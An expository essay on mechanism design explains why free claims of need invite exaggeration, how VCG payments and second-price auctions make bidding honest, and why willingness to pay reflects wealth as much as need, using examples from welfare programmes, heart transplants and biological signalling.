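# Charging claimants to reveal their need, and why payment also measures wealth

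## Why a generous giver cannot take claims of need at face value

Charities, public agencies and hospitals often have less rent assistance, medicine or donated organs than people ask for, and they want what they have to go where it will help most. Dividing an AI system's working time among several users raises the same problem. It is hard to solve mainly because each person who asks knows roughly how much the help would benefit them, while the giver sees little more than what people report.

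Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information, has a standard remedy for exaggerated claims: make claims cost money. The most famous version is the VCG payment (after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves), which charges each person the loss their presence causes the others. Fees, deposits and stakes are simpler versions. When the aim is to help those in need, all of these methods have the same weakness, because what people will pay depends on how much money they have.

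The *giver* is whoever allocates a good and wants it to improve total wellbeing as much as possible. A *claimant* is anyone who asks the giver for the good, and their *need* is how much it would improve their wellbeing, on a scale that compares people. A winter coat does more for someone who sleeps outdoors than for someone with two coats at home, so the rough sleeper has the greater need, however insistently the other person asks. The scale is a strong assumption, because no instrument measures wellbeing in common units, and philosophers and economists have long argued over whether such comparisons make sense at all. But a giver who wants to maximise total wellbeing is committed to making them, if only roughly.

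### Free reports and the race to the top of the scale

Suppose the giver has one item and three claimants, Ana, Ben and Cara, whose needs are 120, 40 and 50 respectively. A giver who could see these figures would give the item to Ana, for a gain of 120.

This giver sees only a form on which each claimant states a need between 0 and 200, and it announces that the highest figure wins. Ben would get nothing by writing his true need of 40, so he writes 200, which gives him a chance of winning and leaves him no worse off if he loses. Cara, whose need is 50, does the same. Ana's true figure of 120 would now lose, so she writes 200 too. Since the three forms are identical, the giver has to draw lots, for an expected gain of (120 + 40 + 50) / 3 = 70.

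The shortfall of 50 is the value of the missing information in this illustration. A scheme that found Ana every time but used up more than 50 units of wellbeing would therefore be worse than the lottery. Believing the forms can also be worse than ignoring them. If Ana alone answers honestly while the other two write 200, the item goes to Ben or Cara, and the expected gain drops to 45.

Could the giver do something cleverer with the same forms? Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, study a giver who hands out identical objects without using money and can check only some of the claims. Write P(t) for the chance that a claimant who reports need t gets an object, and A(t) for the chance that the giver checks that report. A liar who copies the report t gets the object only when no check exposes the lie, which happens with chance P(t) − A(t).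 An honest claimant always has at least the lowest chance on offer, P_min. For honesty to pay at every level of need, the giver therefore needs

A(t) ≥ P(t) − P_min.

If the highest reports bring a 60 per cent chance of receiving the gift and the lowest bring a 20 per cent chance, the giver must check the highest reports at least 40 per cent of the time. Without checks, every report must bring the same chance, as in a lottery. A giver who already knew something about the claimants could use that knowledge to favour one of them, but the reports would still not help the giver choose.

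A claimant deciding whether to exaggerate compares the benefit of the object times the chance of getting it by exaggerating with the same benefit times the chance of getting it by being honest. The benefit appears on both sides and cancels out, so someone who would gain only a little from the object has just as much reason to exaggerate as someone whose life depends on it.

Economists call a rule *truthful* when no claimant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. A shop with fixed prices comes close to this. If the shop asks customers what a kettle is worth to them and sells one at the marked price to anyone who names a higher figure, a customer who lies can only miss a kettle he wanted at that price or buy one for more than it is worth to him. A lottery is also truthful, because reports don't affect its outcome. The giver wants a truthful rule that still uses the reports.

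Free talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that costless statements are never credible and the view that they generally lead to efficient outcomes. Their credibility depends largely on whether the two sides want the same thing. A shelter that hands out boots can expect honest answers about shoe size, because claimants want boots that fit, but not about who needs boots most, because every claimant wants to be chosen.

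### Believing claims and distrusting them

Claimants can exploit a giver who believes them, but disbelieving everyone would prevent the giver from helping people whose claims are true. Records from real programmes show both problems, and also show that people differ in how far they will exaggerate.

Oportunidades, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, decided who was eligible from self-reported information followed by a home visit, so researchers could compare what applicants reported with what they had. In *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, Martinelli and Parker (2009) found that applicants widely left out goods and home comforts they had, and that larger benefits encouraged them to do so. About 80 per cent of participants who owned a vehicle failed to report it, according to an account of an event on the research by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. But applicants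 also commonly claimed to own goods linked to social status that they did not have, which Martinelli and Parker attribute to embarrassment. A giver therefore cannot correct the forms by subtracting the same amount from every claim, because some applicants exaggerate their need and others understate it. If it takes the forms at face value, it favours those who hide a car over those who are too ashamed to admit what they lack.

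The US system for allocating donor hearts acts on some claims of need before checking them. It sorts adults on the waiting list into six statuses by medical urgency. A transplant centre can request an exception by arguing that its patient's need is as urgent as that of patients who meet the standard criteria for a higher status. The patient moves up at once, and a regional review board judges the request later. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests Among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) reports that centres made such requests for 11,508 of the 30,369 adults who joined the list between October 2018 and May 2025. The boards approved 96.9 per cent of the requests. About 26 per cent of the patients with requests received a heart before the board received the paperwork, and 174 patients received one on a request that the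 board later refused.

The researchers had matching records for 163 of those 174 hearts, and estimated that these could have been offered first to 11,374 other candidates. Within six weeks, about a third of the candidates passed over had received a heart anyway, while 1.4 per cent had died or been removed from the list because their condition had worsened. The refused requests cannot account for all of these deaths and removals, since 163 hearts could not have served 11,374 people. But the hearts went to patients whose claims of urgency failed on review, ahead of others with a stronger case.

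Refusing all exceptions would have pushed some of the sicker patients down the waiting list, although many exceptions went to patients who look less urgent than their status implies. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution among status 1 and 2 adult…*, compared patients by a 50-point score that predicts death on the waiting list from laboratory values and the use of heart-support devices. In Status 1, the most urgent, 33 per cent of patients with exceptions scored below 40, against under 2 per cent of those who had met the standard criteria. In Status 2 the shares were 41 and 19 per cent. But the other two thirds or so of Status 1 patients with exceptions scored 40 or more, and in Statuses 3 and 4 the patients with exceptions were generally sicker than the rest.

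The figures also don't prove that doctors exaggerate. Fatma and colleagues did not read the individual requests, and their score is a rough guide. Among the more urgent patients with exceptions, it gives a patient who dies a higher risk than one who survives in only about 68 per cent of pairs. A doctor who writes an urgent letter for a patient with a low score may be exaggerating or may have noticed something the score leaves out, and the review board has to decide without knowing which.

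### What changes when a claim has a cost

More checking would help, but checks take time and experts, and many kinds of need can't be checked. The alternative is *screening*, which means offering terms that lead different kinds of claimant to make different choices. An airline screens its passengers when it sells a cheap ticket with fixed dates alongside an expensive flexible one. Holidaymakers mostly buy the cheap ticket and business travellers mostly buy the flexible one, so the airline doesn't have to ask why anyone is travelling.

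Screening requires something that is harder for some people than for others. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) models claimants who compete for scarce items by signaling how deserving they are. They can exaggerate, as when applicants for public housing conceal income, but larger exaggerations take more effort, so the signals remain partly informative. That effort is wasted, however, and Li and Qiu find that with many claimants the giver does better by leaving part of the allocation to chance, which weakens the incentive to exaggerate. If lying took no effort, these claimants would be in the same position as Ana, Ben and Cara with the free form.

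A payment is a different kind of burden, because somebody receives the money and it need not be wasted. Its effect on the three claimants depends on how much a dollar matters to each of them. The *value of money*, which economists often write as λ (lambda), is how much one extra dollar improves a person's wellbeing. It is usually higher for the poor. Ten dollars may decide whether a poor family eats properly on the last day of the month, while a surgeon may not notice the money. In *Inequality and Market Design*, Dworczak uses λ for the social value of giving someone a dollar, which is slightly broader because it can also reflect moral reasons for favouring a person. He points out that a giver usually cannot observe λ and cannot simply ask about it, because people would distort their answers once those answers affected what they received. People have the same reason to exaggerate their poverty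 as their need, as the undeclared vehicles in Mexico suggest.

*Willingness to pay* is the most a claimant would give for the good. It is roughly need divided by λ, the value of money to the claimant, so it rises with need and falls with λ. *Mechanism Design for Unequal Societies* (Reuter and Groh, 2020) gives the example of a billionaire who wants an object less than an ordinary worker does but can still offer more for it. A *cash limit* is the most a claimant can pay now, however much the good is worth to them. A tenant who would pay $500 to stop an eviction may have only $80 until payday. In ordinary speech, *ability to pay* covers both the high λ of someone with little money and the cash limit.

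The full illustration, which later sections reuse, is this:

| Claimant | Need | Value of money (λ) | Cash at hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 120 | 4 | $20 |
| Ben | 40 | 0.5 | ample |
| Cara | 50 | 1 | ample |

Ana's willingness to pay is 120 / 4 = $30, but she can pay only $20. The table uses a λ that stays constant over the sums involved. This is a simplification, because Ana's last dollar surely matters more to her than her first, so her λ should rise as she spends her $20. Reuter and Groh make the same simplification to keep the mathematics manageable. In their model, the value of money differs between people but is fixed for each person.

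Charging a price prevents the cancellation that made the free form useless. A claimant with need v who pays p dollars for the item gains v − λp, so people with a small enough v now stay away. Need therefore affects what people do, which it did not when reports were free. But their choice also depends on λ, and the giver sees neither v nor λ. The lottery yields 70 on average, while a giver who could see need would get 120. Does charging claimants recover the information that accounts for this difference?

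## How to set a VCG payment, and what it makes claimants reveal

Charging claimants reveals information that a form that is free to submit can't, but it measures this in dollars rather than units of need. Economists turned to money because rules that don't use it face a very general obstacle.

Suppose a charity will fund one of three services for a street of nine households: a Saturday clinic, a bus to the hospital or a community kitchen. It asks each household to name its favourite, picks the service with the most votes and settles ties in favour of the clinic. Four households name the clinic and four name the bus. The ninth likes the kitchen best, the bus second and the clinic least. If it answers honestly, the clinic wins the tie, so it does better by naming the bus.

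Counting the answers differently would not remove the problem. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that can produce at least three outcomes, let people rank them in any order, and use neither money nor chance. The only truthful rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always decides the outcome. With only two outcomes, a majority vote is truthful, because there is no compromise outcome to vote for instead of a favorite.

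The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Ana, Ben and Cara's single item, because each of them cares only about getting the item, so not every ranking of the outcomes is possible. Money helps whether or not the theorem applies. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, presents it as an escape from the theorem and points to two properties of money. A ranking shows only that a household prefers the bus to the clinic, while a sum of money measures by how much. Money can also change hands, so a rule can make people pay when their reports change the outcome.

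### From bids to payments

The VCG payment grew out of work on two different problems. As Milgrom (2012), in *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanisms*, recounts, Vickrey in 1961 studied bidders who compete to buy or sell goods, while Clarke in 1971 and Groves in 1973 studied public choices, such as whether to build a bridge. The same procedure handles both:

1. Ask each claimant what every possible outcome is worth to them in dollars.
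2. Add up the reported values for each outcome, and choose the outcome with the largest total.
3. For each claimant, find the largest total the others could have had without that claimant. Subtract what the others get from the chosen outcome, and charge the claimant the difference.

In the illustration, an honest bid equals the claimant's willingness to pay, which is $30 for Ana, 40 / 0.5 = $80 for Ben and 50 / 1 = $50 for Cara. There are three outcomes, one for each possible winner, and each claimant values only the outcome in which they win. The outcome in which Ben wins has the largest total value, $80, so he gets the item.

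| Claimant | Bid | Others' best total without them | Others' total when Ben wins | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $30 | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| Ben | $80 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Cara | $50 | $80 | $80 | $0 |

If Ben had stayed away, Cara would have won the item, which is worth $50 to her. Ben therefore pays $50, the value the others lose because he takes part. Ana and Cara pay nothing because their taking part doesn't change who wins. With a single item, the procedure is always a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

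In the second-price auction, Ben's bid determines whether he wins but not what he pays. Any bid above $50 gets him the item for $50, which leaves him $30 better off, and any bid below $50 loses it. Cara could win only by bidding more than $80, and she would then pay $80 for something worth $50 to her. If the winner instead paid their own bid, Ben would gain nothing by bidding $80, since that is what the item is worth to him. He would do better to bid just above Cara, but he can't see her bid and would have to guess it. If he guessed too low, the item would go to her.

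### Why honesty is the best report

The same reasoning works for any number of claimants and outcomes. Write b_i(a) for the dollar value that claimant i reports for outcome a, and a* for the outcome with the largest total of reports. A Groves payment is any payment of the form

p_i = h_i − Σ_{j≠i} b_j(a*).

The sum is the total value that everyone except claimant i reports for the chosen outcome. The term h_i can be any amount and may depend on the others' reports, but not on claimant i's.

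To see why honesty pays, hold the others' reports fixed, whether or not they are honest. Let w_i(a) be what outcome a is really worth to claimant i in dollars. If the giver chooses a, claimant i's gain after paying is

w_i(a) − p_i = w_i(a) + Σ_{j≠i} b_j(a) − h_i.

Claimant i can't affect h_i, so the best outcome for them is the one that maximizes w_i(a) + Σ_{j≠i} b_j(a). The giver chooses the outcome that maximizes b_i(a) + Σ_{j≠i} b_j(a). When claimant i reports honestly, b_i equals w_i, so the giver picks the outcome that is best for claimant i. A false report can't improve on that outcome for them. Since this holds whatever the others report, the rule is truthful.

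Holmström (1979) explains in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* that this result took several steps to reach. Clarke proved it for cases where a single number describes each person's preferences. Groves introduced the general scheme for people who could communicate only part of what they knew. He and Martin Loeb later showed that if people could communicate everything they knew, each would do best to report honestly, whatever the others did.

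The choice of h_i affects how much money changes hands, but not whether claimants do best by bidding honestly. The simplest choice is zero. In the auction, each claimant would then be paid the total value the others receive. When Ben wins, the charity would have to pay Ana and Cara $80 each, or $160 in total, on top of giving Ben the item free. Ben would still bid honestly, because if he underbid and let Cara win, he would receive $50 instead of an item worth $80 to him, leaving him $30 worse off.

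Clarke's choice avoids this expense by setting h_i equal to the others' best total without claimant i, which gives the VCG payment in step 3. The charity then never pays anyone, because the others' total at the chosen outcome can't exceed their best total. Honest claimants also never lose by taking part, as long as no outcome harms anybody. An honest claimant's gain is everyone's total at the chosen outcome minus the others' best total. This can't be negative, because the charity could always have chosen the others' favourite outcome, which wouldn't harm the claimant.

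### Why no other payment will do

Could the charity charge Ben slightly more or less than $50 and still get honest bids? Suppose it wants to be *efficient*, meaning it always chooses the outcome with the largest total value in dollars. Then it must give the item to Ben whenever it is worth more than $50 to him, and to Cara whenever it is worth less.

If the price were $45 and the item were worth $47 to Ben, he could bid $51, win, and come out $2 ahead, although the item is worth more to Cara. If the price were $55 and the item were worth $52 to him, he would bid low to avoid overpaying, and the item would go to Cara although it is worth less to her. Only a price of exactly $50 removes both reasons to misstate his value. The charity can still give Ben a rebate or charge him an entry fee, as long as the amount doesn't depend on his bid.

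Laffont and Green (1977) proved in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that rules which are both truthful and efficient must use Groves payments. Their proof relied on a very wide range of possible preferences, so it left open whether a designer who knew more about people's preferences could find a better rule. Holmström showed that such a designer usually can't. His proof requires only that any possible set of values can change gradually into any other without passing through an impossible one. This holds, for instance, whenever the average of any two possible sets of values is also possible. A more general version appears in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (2025).

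The result can fail when values come in steps. If every value had to be a whole number of dollars and ties went to Cara, the charity could charge Ben $50.40. He would still want the item at any value of $51 or more and prefer to lose at $50 or less. But this gives the designer very little freedom in setting the payment. Holmström regarded his theorem as bad news because a designer who wants both truthfulness and efficiency has to accept the drawbacks of Groves payments. He singled out the fact that the payments need not add up to zero, so money can leave the group of claimants.

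A giver who doesn't insist on the largest dollar total can choose from more payment rules. For a single item, Nisan shows that a rule in which losers pay nothing is truthful if it meets two conditions. Raising a bid must never turn a winner into a loser, and the winner must pay the lowest bid that would still have won. A shop's fixed price meets both conditions, and so does an auction that counts each dollar bid by a family with children as two. In that auction, such a family's $30 bid counts as $60 and beats a $50 bid from a rival without children. The family pays $25, because any higher bid would have won.

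Roberts' theorem allows fewer truthful rules when there are three or more outcomes and people may value them in any way. A truthful rule that can produce every outcome must then maximise a weighted total of the reported values, possibly with a fixed bonus for some outcomes. The charity has to set the weights without looking at the bids, because a family that could raise its own weight through its answers on the form would have a reason to write whatever raised it most.

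### Working through a shared decision

VCG payments also apply when everyone has to live with the same result. Return to the choice of a service for the street, now with Ana, Ben and Cara as the only residents. As an illustration, suppose that the three services cost the charity the same and are worth these amounts to them:

| Resident | Clinic | Bus | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20 | $15 | $0 |
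| Ben | $0 | $45 | $30 |
| Cara | $30 | $0 | $25 |
| Total | $50 | $60 | $55 |

If all three report honestly, the charity chooses the bus. Without Ana, it would have chosen the kitchen, which is worth $55 to Ben and Cara together. The bus is worth $45 to them, so Ana pays the $10 difference. Without Ben, it would have chosen the clinic, which is worth $50 to Ana and Cara together. The bus is worth $15 to them, so Ben pays the $35 difference. Without Cara, it would still have chosen the bus, so she pays nothing.

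Unlike the ninth household in the vote, Ana has no reason to misstate her preferences. Her favourite is the clinic, and she might try to get it by claiming that it is worth $40 to her. The clinic would then win with a total of $70. But Ben and Cara would get $30 from it instead of $55 from the kitchen, so Ana would owe the $25 difference for a clinic worth $20 to her. She would lose $5, whereas she comes out $5 ahead by being honest. She might instead try to avoid paying by claiming that the bus is worth nothing to her, but then the kitchen would win, and she has no use for it.

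These payments reflect how much each resident changes the decision, and they don't necessarily cover the project's cost. Suppose a footbridge costs $100 and is worth $60, $30 and $30 to three residents. The total value is $120, so the bridge is worth building. Removing any one resident's value would bring the total below $100, so each resident pays the gap between the cost and the other two's total value. They pay $40, $10 and $10, which leaves $40 of the cost uncovered. Nisan shows that no truthful rule can recover the full cost if it builds the bridge whenever the total value exceeds the cost and never leaves anyone worse off. The shortfall may not matter to a charity that already meant to subsidise the bridge, but it would matter to a public agency that hoped the payments would fund its projects.

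### Which assumptions can give way

The proof measures a claimant's gain as the dollar value of the outcome minus the payment. This is correct when wellbeing is linear in money, as in the illustration, where each claimant's λ stays constant. Economists call such preferences *quasilinear*. The proof still works if λ differs between people, because dividing a claimant's gain in wellbeing, v − λp, by λ gives v/λ − p, which is willingness to pay minus the payment.

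Linearity is doubtful when the sums are large for the people paying them. A family that has just spent a week's wages will usually be willing to pay less for the next thing it needs. Economists call this an *income effect*.

A second-price auction for one item stays truthful despite income effects, provided that bidders have enough cash. Suppose each dollar Cara spends hurts her more than the one before. She either gets the item at the higher of the other two bids, a price she can't change, or gets nothing. If she bids the most she is willing to pay, she wins when the price is below that amount and loses when it is above, as she would want.

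The result extends to several identical items as long as nobody can receive more than one. Saitoh and Serizawa (2005), in *Vickrey Allocation Rule with Income Effect*, give the example of a government that allocates operating licences to companies, where a high price may damage a company's ability to use the licence. They show that Vickrey's rule is the only truthful rule that never pays claimants, never leaves anyone worse off and is *Pareto-efficient*, which means that no other allocation could help one party without hurting another. For items that differ from one another, again with at most one per person, Morimoto and Serizawa (2015), in *Strategy-proofness and efficiency with non-quasi-linear preferences*, single out a rule that uses the lowest set of prices at which everyone can have the item they would choose.

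Once people can receive several units, this no longer holds. Vickrey's rule works when all bidders have quasilinear preferences. *Efficient and strategy-proof multi-unit object allocation problems with money* (Shinozaki, Kazumura and Serizawa, 2025) shows that it takes only one additional kind of preference, with an income effect and under which each further unit is worth less than the one before, to rule out any rule that is truthful and Pareto-efficient, leaves nobody worse off, and pays nothing to those who receive no units. When several people each receive some of the units, a claimant may be able to misreport to get a number that suits them better.

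A rule can meet all four requirements despite income effects if each further unit is worth at least as much to a claimant as the one before, because a single claimant then typically takes everything. But charities rarely hand out such goods. The first sack of coal in a cold house does more good than the fifth, so a charity that sells coal by the sack to families on tight budgets should expect to give up at least one of the requirements.

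Income effects also complicate shared decisions, because a claimant may have no single honest figure to report. Ana valued the clinic at $5 more than the bus. If that difference changes once she has paid $10, she has no way to report the change on the charity's form.

The proof also assumes that everyone can pay what they owe, and Ana, who bid $30 with only $20 in hand, might not be able to. The charity can limit each bid to the cash the claimant has, but that changes who wins. For a single item, *Strategy-proof allocation problem with hard budget constraints and income effects* (Wakabayashi, Sakai and Shinozaki, 2024) describes truncated versions of Vickrey's rule that remain truthful under strict cash limits but are efficient only in a weaker sense.

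Collusion does more damage, because the proof only shows that no claimant can gain by lying alone. In the auction, Cara could agree to bid nothing. Ben would then pay Ana's bid of $30 instead of $50, and he could give Cara half of the $20 he saved. The item would still go to Ben, so only the charity would lose money.

In the shared decision, collusion can also change the result. Suppose Ana and Cara each claim that the clinic is worth $100 to her. The clinic wins with a total of $200, but either bid would have been enough without the other. Neither changes the decision on her own, so neither pays anything, even though the bus is worth more to the three residents together. If only one of them had exaggerated, she would have had to pay. A giver therefore has less reason to trust the bids when claimants know one another, as neighbours or relatives do, than when they are strangers.

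### What an honest bid contains

When all the assumptions hold, the proof shows only that claimants will truthfully reveal what each outcome is worth to them in dollars. It doesn't cover their need, because Nisan defines a person's value for an outcome as an amount of some currency, and the proof uses only such amounts. A VCG rule therefore maximises total willingness to pay, which matches total need only if a dollar matters equally to everyone.

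Ben's bid of $80 is honest. Someone with eight times his need, to whom each dollar mattered eight times as much, would also honestly bid $80. The charity would see the same bid from both claimants, so the rule would treat them the same way.

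## Why the highest bid need not come from the greatest need

All three claimants in the auction bid honestly, and the item went to Ben, who needed it least. Ben bid $80 with a need of 40, Cara bid $50 with a need of 50, and Ana bid $30 with a need of 120, so the order of the bids was the reverse of the order of need.

A claimant with need v gains v − λp from buying at price p, and this falls to zero when p = v/λ. Therefore

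willingness to pay = need / λ.

Ana's need is three times Ben's, but each dollar matters eight times as much to her, so her bid is three-eighths of his. She would outbid him only if her need were more than eight times his.

The item is worth 40 units of wellbeing to Ben, and paying $50 lowers his wellbeing by 0.5 × 50 = 25 units, so his net gain is 15. Ana and Cara get nothing, so the total gain is also 15, far below the lottery's average of 70. This total excludes any good the charity can do with Ben's $50, which matters when it decides whether to charge at all.

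### Two claimants whom no price can separate

Take the claimant with eight times Ben's need and eight times his λ, and call her Dora. Her need is 320, her λ is 4 and, like Ben, she bids $80. The charity might hope to tell them apart with a more elaborate set of offers, such as these:

| Offer | Ben's gain | Dora's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The item for certain, for $60 | 40 − 30 = 10 | 320 − 240 = 80 |
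| A half chance of the item, for $10 win or lose | 20 − 5 = 15 | 160 − 40 = 120 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Both choose the half chance. Dora gains eight times as much from it, but the charity sees only the choice.

No other set of offers would do better. Any offer comes down to a chance x of getting the item and a payment t, and it gives a claimant a gain of

v × x − λ × t.

Dividing this by λ gives

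(v/λ) × x − t.

Since λ is positive, dividing by it rescales every gain without changing the order of the offers. Two claimants with the same v/λ therefore rank all offers the same way. This also holds for offers in which the charity pays the claimant, and for auctions, because once the other bids are fixed, each possible bid gives the claimant some chance of winning and some payment.

The problem therefore comes from using money, not from the VCG payment. A fixed price, an entry fee or any other kind of auction would also treat Ben and Dora alike. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) build a theory of market design around such pairs in *Redistribution through Markets*. They point out that a poor person who desperately needs both a good and money can be willing to trade one for the other at the same rate as a rich person who barely needs either.

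Asking claimants for their λ usually fails because they would distort their answers, but Dworczak notes an exception when willingness to pay can take only certain values. Suppose the charity offers the item for $60 or a half chance of it for $20. Anyone willing to pay $80 for the item is indifferent between the two, so the charity could ask the poor to take one and the rich to take the other. Complying would leave them no better or worse off. Someone willing to pay $81 would prefer to buy the item for $60. When values vary continuously, hardly anyone is indifferent, so the method fails.

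The proof treats each person's λ as constant. If a dollar matters more to people as they run short, a designer can infer something about their wealth from their choices. Reuter and Groh describe a model by the economist Huesmann in which the designer gets rich and poor claimants to reveal their wealth, but the model assumes that everyone benefits equally from the good and has the same underlying preferences. Without such an assumption, the designer still can't infer need from choices, because a person who felt every gain and loss eight times as strongly would make the same choices.

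A giver who already knows each claimant's λ can multiply it by the claimant's bid to recover their need. Ana's $30 then counts as 120, Ben's $80 as 40 and Cara's $50 as 50. Ana wins and pays the lowest bid that would still have beaten Cara's, which is 50 / 4 = $12.50. She can afford this even with only $20 in hand. For a designer who has only partial information about λ, Reuter and Groh propose a similar scheme, an auction with minimum bids and bidding subsidies for people who are likely to be poor. They see their results as a reason for the income-dependent fees that German kindergartens charge. In each case, the information about wealth has to come from outside the auction, for example from tax records.

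### When a cost does reveal need

Ben and Dora are a special case because they have the same ratio of need to λ. Most pairs of claimants have different ratios, so a price can separate them, but the giver also needs the needier claimant to be the one who pays.

Biologists face a similar question when they study begging. A hungry chick gains more from food than a well-fed one, but both have a reason to beg. John Maynard Smith reduced the problem to the *Sir Philip Sidney game*. It is named after an English soldier and poet who, according to the story, was dying of his wounds when he gave his water to a man whose need he judged greater.

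*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes a version with a parent and a child. The child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. It can stay silent or send a signal that lowers its *fitness* (its success in surviving and reproducing) by c. The parent then decides whether to give the child a resource. Without the resource, a needy child loses a in fitness and a healthy child loses a smaller amount, b. A parent that gives the resource away loses d. Because the two are related, each values the other's fitness at a fraction k of its own.

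The parent wants to help a needy child but not a healthy one if ka ≥ d ≥ kb. Suppose it gives the resource only when it sees the signal. A needy child gains a by signalling and a healthy one gains b. Either of them pays c, and also counts the parent's loss as a loss of kd to itself. The needy child signals and the healthy child stays silent when

a ≥ c + kd ≥ b.

This is the usual mathematical argument for the *handicap principle*, the theory that when two sides' interests conflict, a signal can be honest only if the sender gives something up to send it.

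If claimants care nothing about the charity's loss, k is zero, which leaves a ≥ c ≥ b. A fee must be low enough for the needy to pay and high enough to deter everyone else. If λ were 1 for both Ana and Ben, any fee between $40 and $120 would separate them, because only Ana would pay.

With their actual values of money, paying a fee of c dollars lowers Ana's wellbeing by 4c units and Ben's by 0.5c. Ana pays only if the fee is below $30, and Ben stays away only if it is above $80, so no fee can keep Ana and turn Ben away. Between $30 and $80, Ben pays and Ana leaves, so a charity that took payment as a sign of need would help Ben, who needs it less. A fee can pick out the needier of two claimants only if their needs differ by a larger factor than their values of money. Ana's need is 3 times Ben's, but her value of money is 8 times his.

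The Sidney game avoids this difficulty by charging needy and healthy children the same cost. According to *One problem, too many solutions*, the biologist Godfray's standard model of begging also assumes that a signal's cost doesn't depend on the offspring's condition. The paper finds infinitely many honest equilibria when the cost can vary with condition, including some in which certain signallers gain from the signal itself. Unequal costs therefore don't rule out honesty. They help if the signal is easier for the needy to bear but hurt if it is harder, as a cash payment usually is for the poor.

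Even where signalling imposes a suitable burden, the two sides may not settle on honest signalling. Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest signalling was a possible equilibrium, each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. In almost half of these versions, honest signalling emerged from only a very small share of starting points. Partial honesty was much more likely to evolve when the signal was too small a burden to deter healthy children. In that equilibrium, some healthy children also signal, and parents respond to only some of the signals.

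A low fee could work in the same way for a charity. Suppose again that λ is 1 for everyone and that each application costs $20. If payment guaranteed the item, Ben would pay. If only half of the paid applications succeeded, his expected gain would be 0.5 × 40 − 20 = 0, so he would have no particular reason to apply. Ana's expected gain would be 40. Some people like Ben might still apply, so payment would be evidence of need but not proof.

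A donor may also do better to give without requiring a signal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, had pairs of learning programs play the Sidney game repeatedly. For most settings, the donor learned to give and the recipient learned not to signal. The test is limited because the recipient was either always or never in need in the runs they report, so a signal could not tell the donor anything new. They say, however, that the chance of need makes no difference to the result. The outcome makes sense if the donor cares enough about the recipient, since signalling harms someone the donor wants to help. A charity with a coat for everyone who asks could do the same, but a charity with one coat for three people would still have to choose who gets it.

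### How often the higher bidder is the needier one

The illustration was built to reverse the order of need completely, and real groups of claimants will usually be less extreme. Taking logarithms of the formula for willingness to pay shows what determines the damage:

log bid = log need − log λ.

A giver wants differences in bids to reflect only differences in need, so any variation in λ is noise. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation is 0.5 for log need and 1 for log λ. An increase of one standard deviation then multiplies need by about 1.6 and λ by about 2.7. If the two are independent, the correlation between log bids and log needs is 0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²), or about 0.45.

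But need and λ are often related, because poverty creates some needs and illness can cause both need and poverty. Write s for the standard deviation of log need, m for that of log λ, and ρ for the correlation between them. The correlation between log bids and log needs is then

(s − ρm) / √(s² + m² − 2ρsm).

The table applies this formula to the same illustrative spreads. The last column gives the chance that the higher of two random bidders also has the greater need, if the logarithms follow a joint bell curve.

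| Correlation of log need and log λ | Correlation of log bid and log need | Chance that the higher bidder is needier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.7 | −0.27 | 41% |

When the correlation between need and λ reaches 0.5, picking the higher bidder is no better than a coin toss for finding the needier person. Above 0.5, higher bidders are on average less needy. The charity couldn't use this by giving the item to the lowest bidder, because everyone would then bid zero.

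Bids indicate need much more accurately when claimants have similar amounts of money. If log λ had a standard deviation of 0.1 and were independent of need, the correlation between log bids and log needs would be 0.98. An employer sharing out parking spaces among managers on similar salaries could therefore learn a lot about their needs from an auction.

Charities are less likely to be in that position. Dworczak expects people who are willing to pay more to have a lower λ on average, and suggests that this pattern is strongest for expensive goods that meet basic needs, such as housing and health care. The pattern should be weaker for goods where differences in taste matter more than differences in wealth.

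In *Willingness to Pay*, Bar-Gill uses US wealth figures to calculate how much more a poorer person could gain from one policy than a richer person would from an alternative, with the richer person still willing to pay more. He assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that doubling wealth benefits everyone equally. For small benefits, someone at the 60th percentile of wealth, with about $170,000, can outbid someone at the 40th, with about $50,000, even when the poorer person would gain about 3.4 times as much. Between the 70th and 30th percentiles, where wealth is about $280,000 and $19,000, the poorer person could gain about 14 times as much and still be outbid.

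For small benefits, these figures roughly equal the ratios of wealth, because a logarithmic curve makes λ inversely proportional to wealth. For the largest benefits Bar-Gill considers, they rise to about 17 and 200, partly because nobody can offer more than they own. The figures depend on the curve he chose and on using net worth to measure how much money matters to people. A newly qualified doctor with student debts may have less wealth than a retired cleaner but can expect a much higher income.

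### When the cash runs out

Ana's shortage of cash has not affected the result so far, because an honest bid of $30 would have lost anyway. Now suppose her need is 400. She would be willing to pay 400 / 4 = $100, more than anyone else, but she can still pay only $20. Ben wins again and pays $50, so the auction fails even to give the item to the person willing to pay the most.

Her bid also doesn't show how great her need is. She would offer $20 if her need were 80, 120 or 400, so even a charity that knew her λ would learn only that her need was at least 80. The most desperate people are likely to hit such a limit, and their bids then stop rising with their need.

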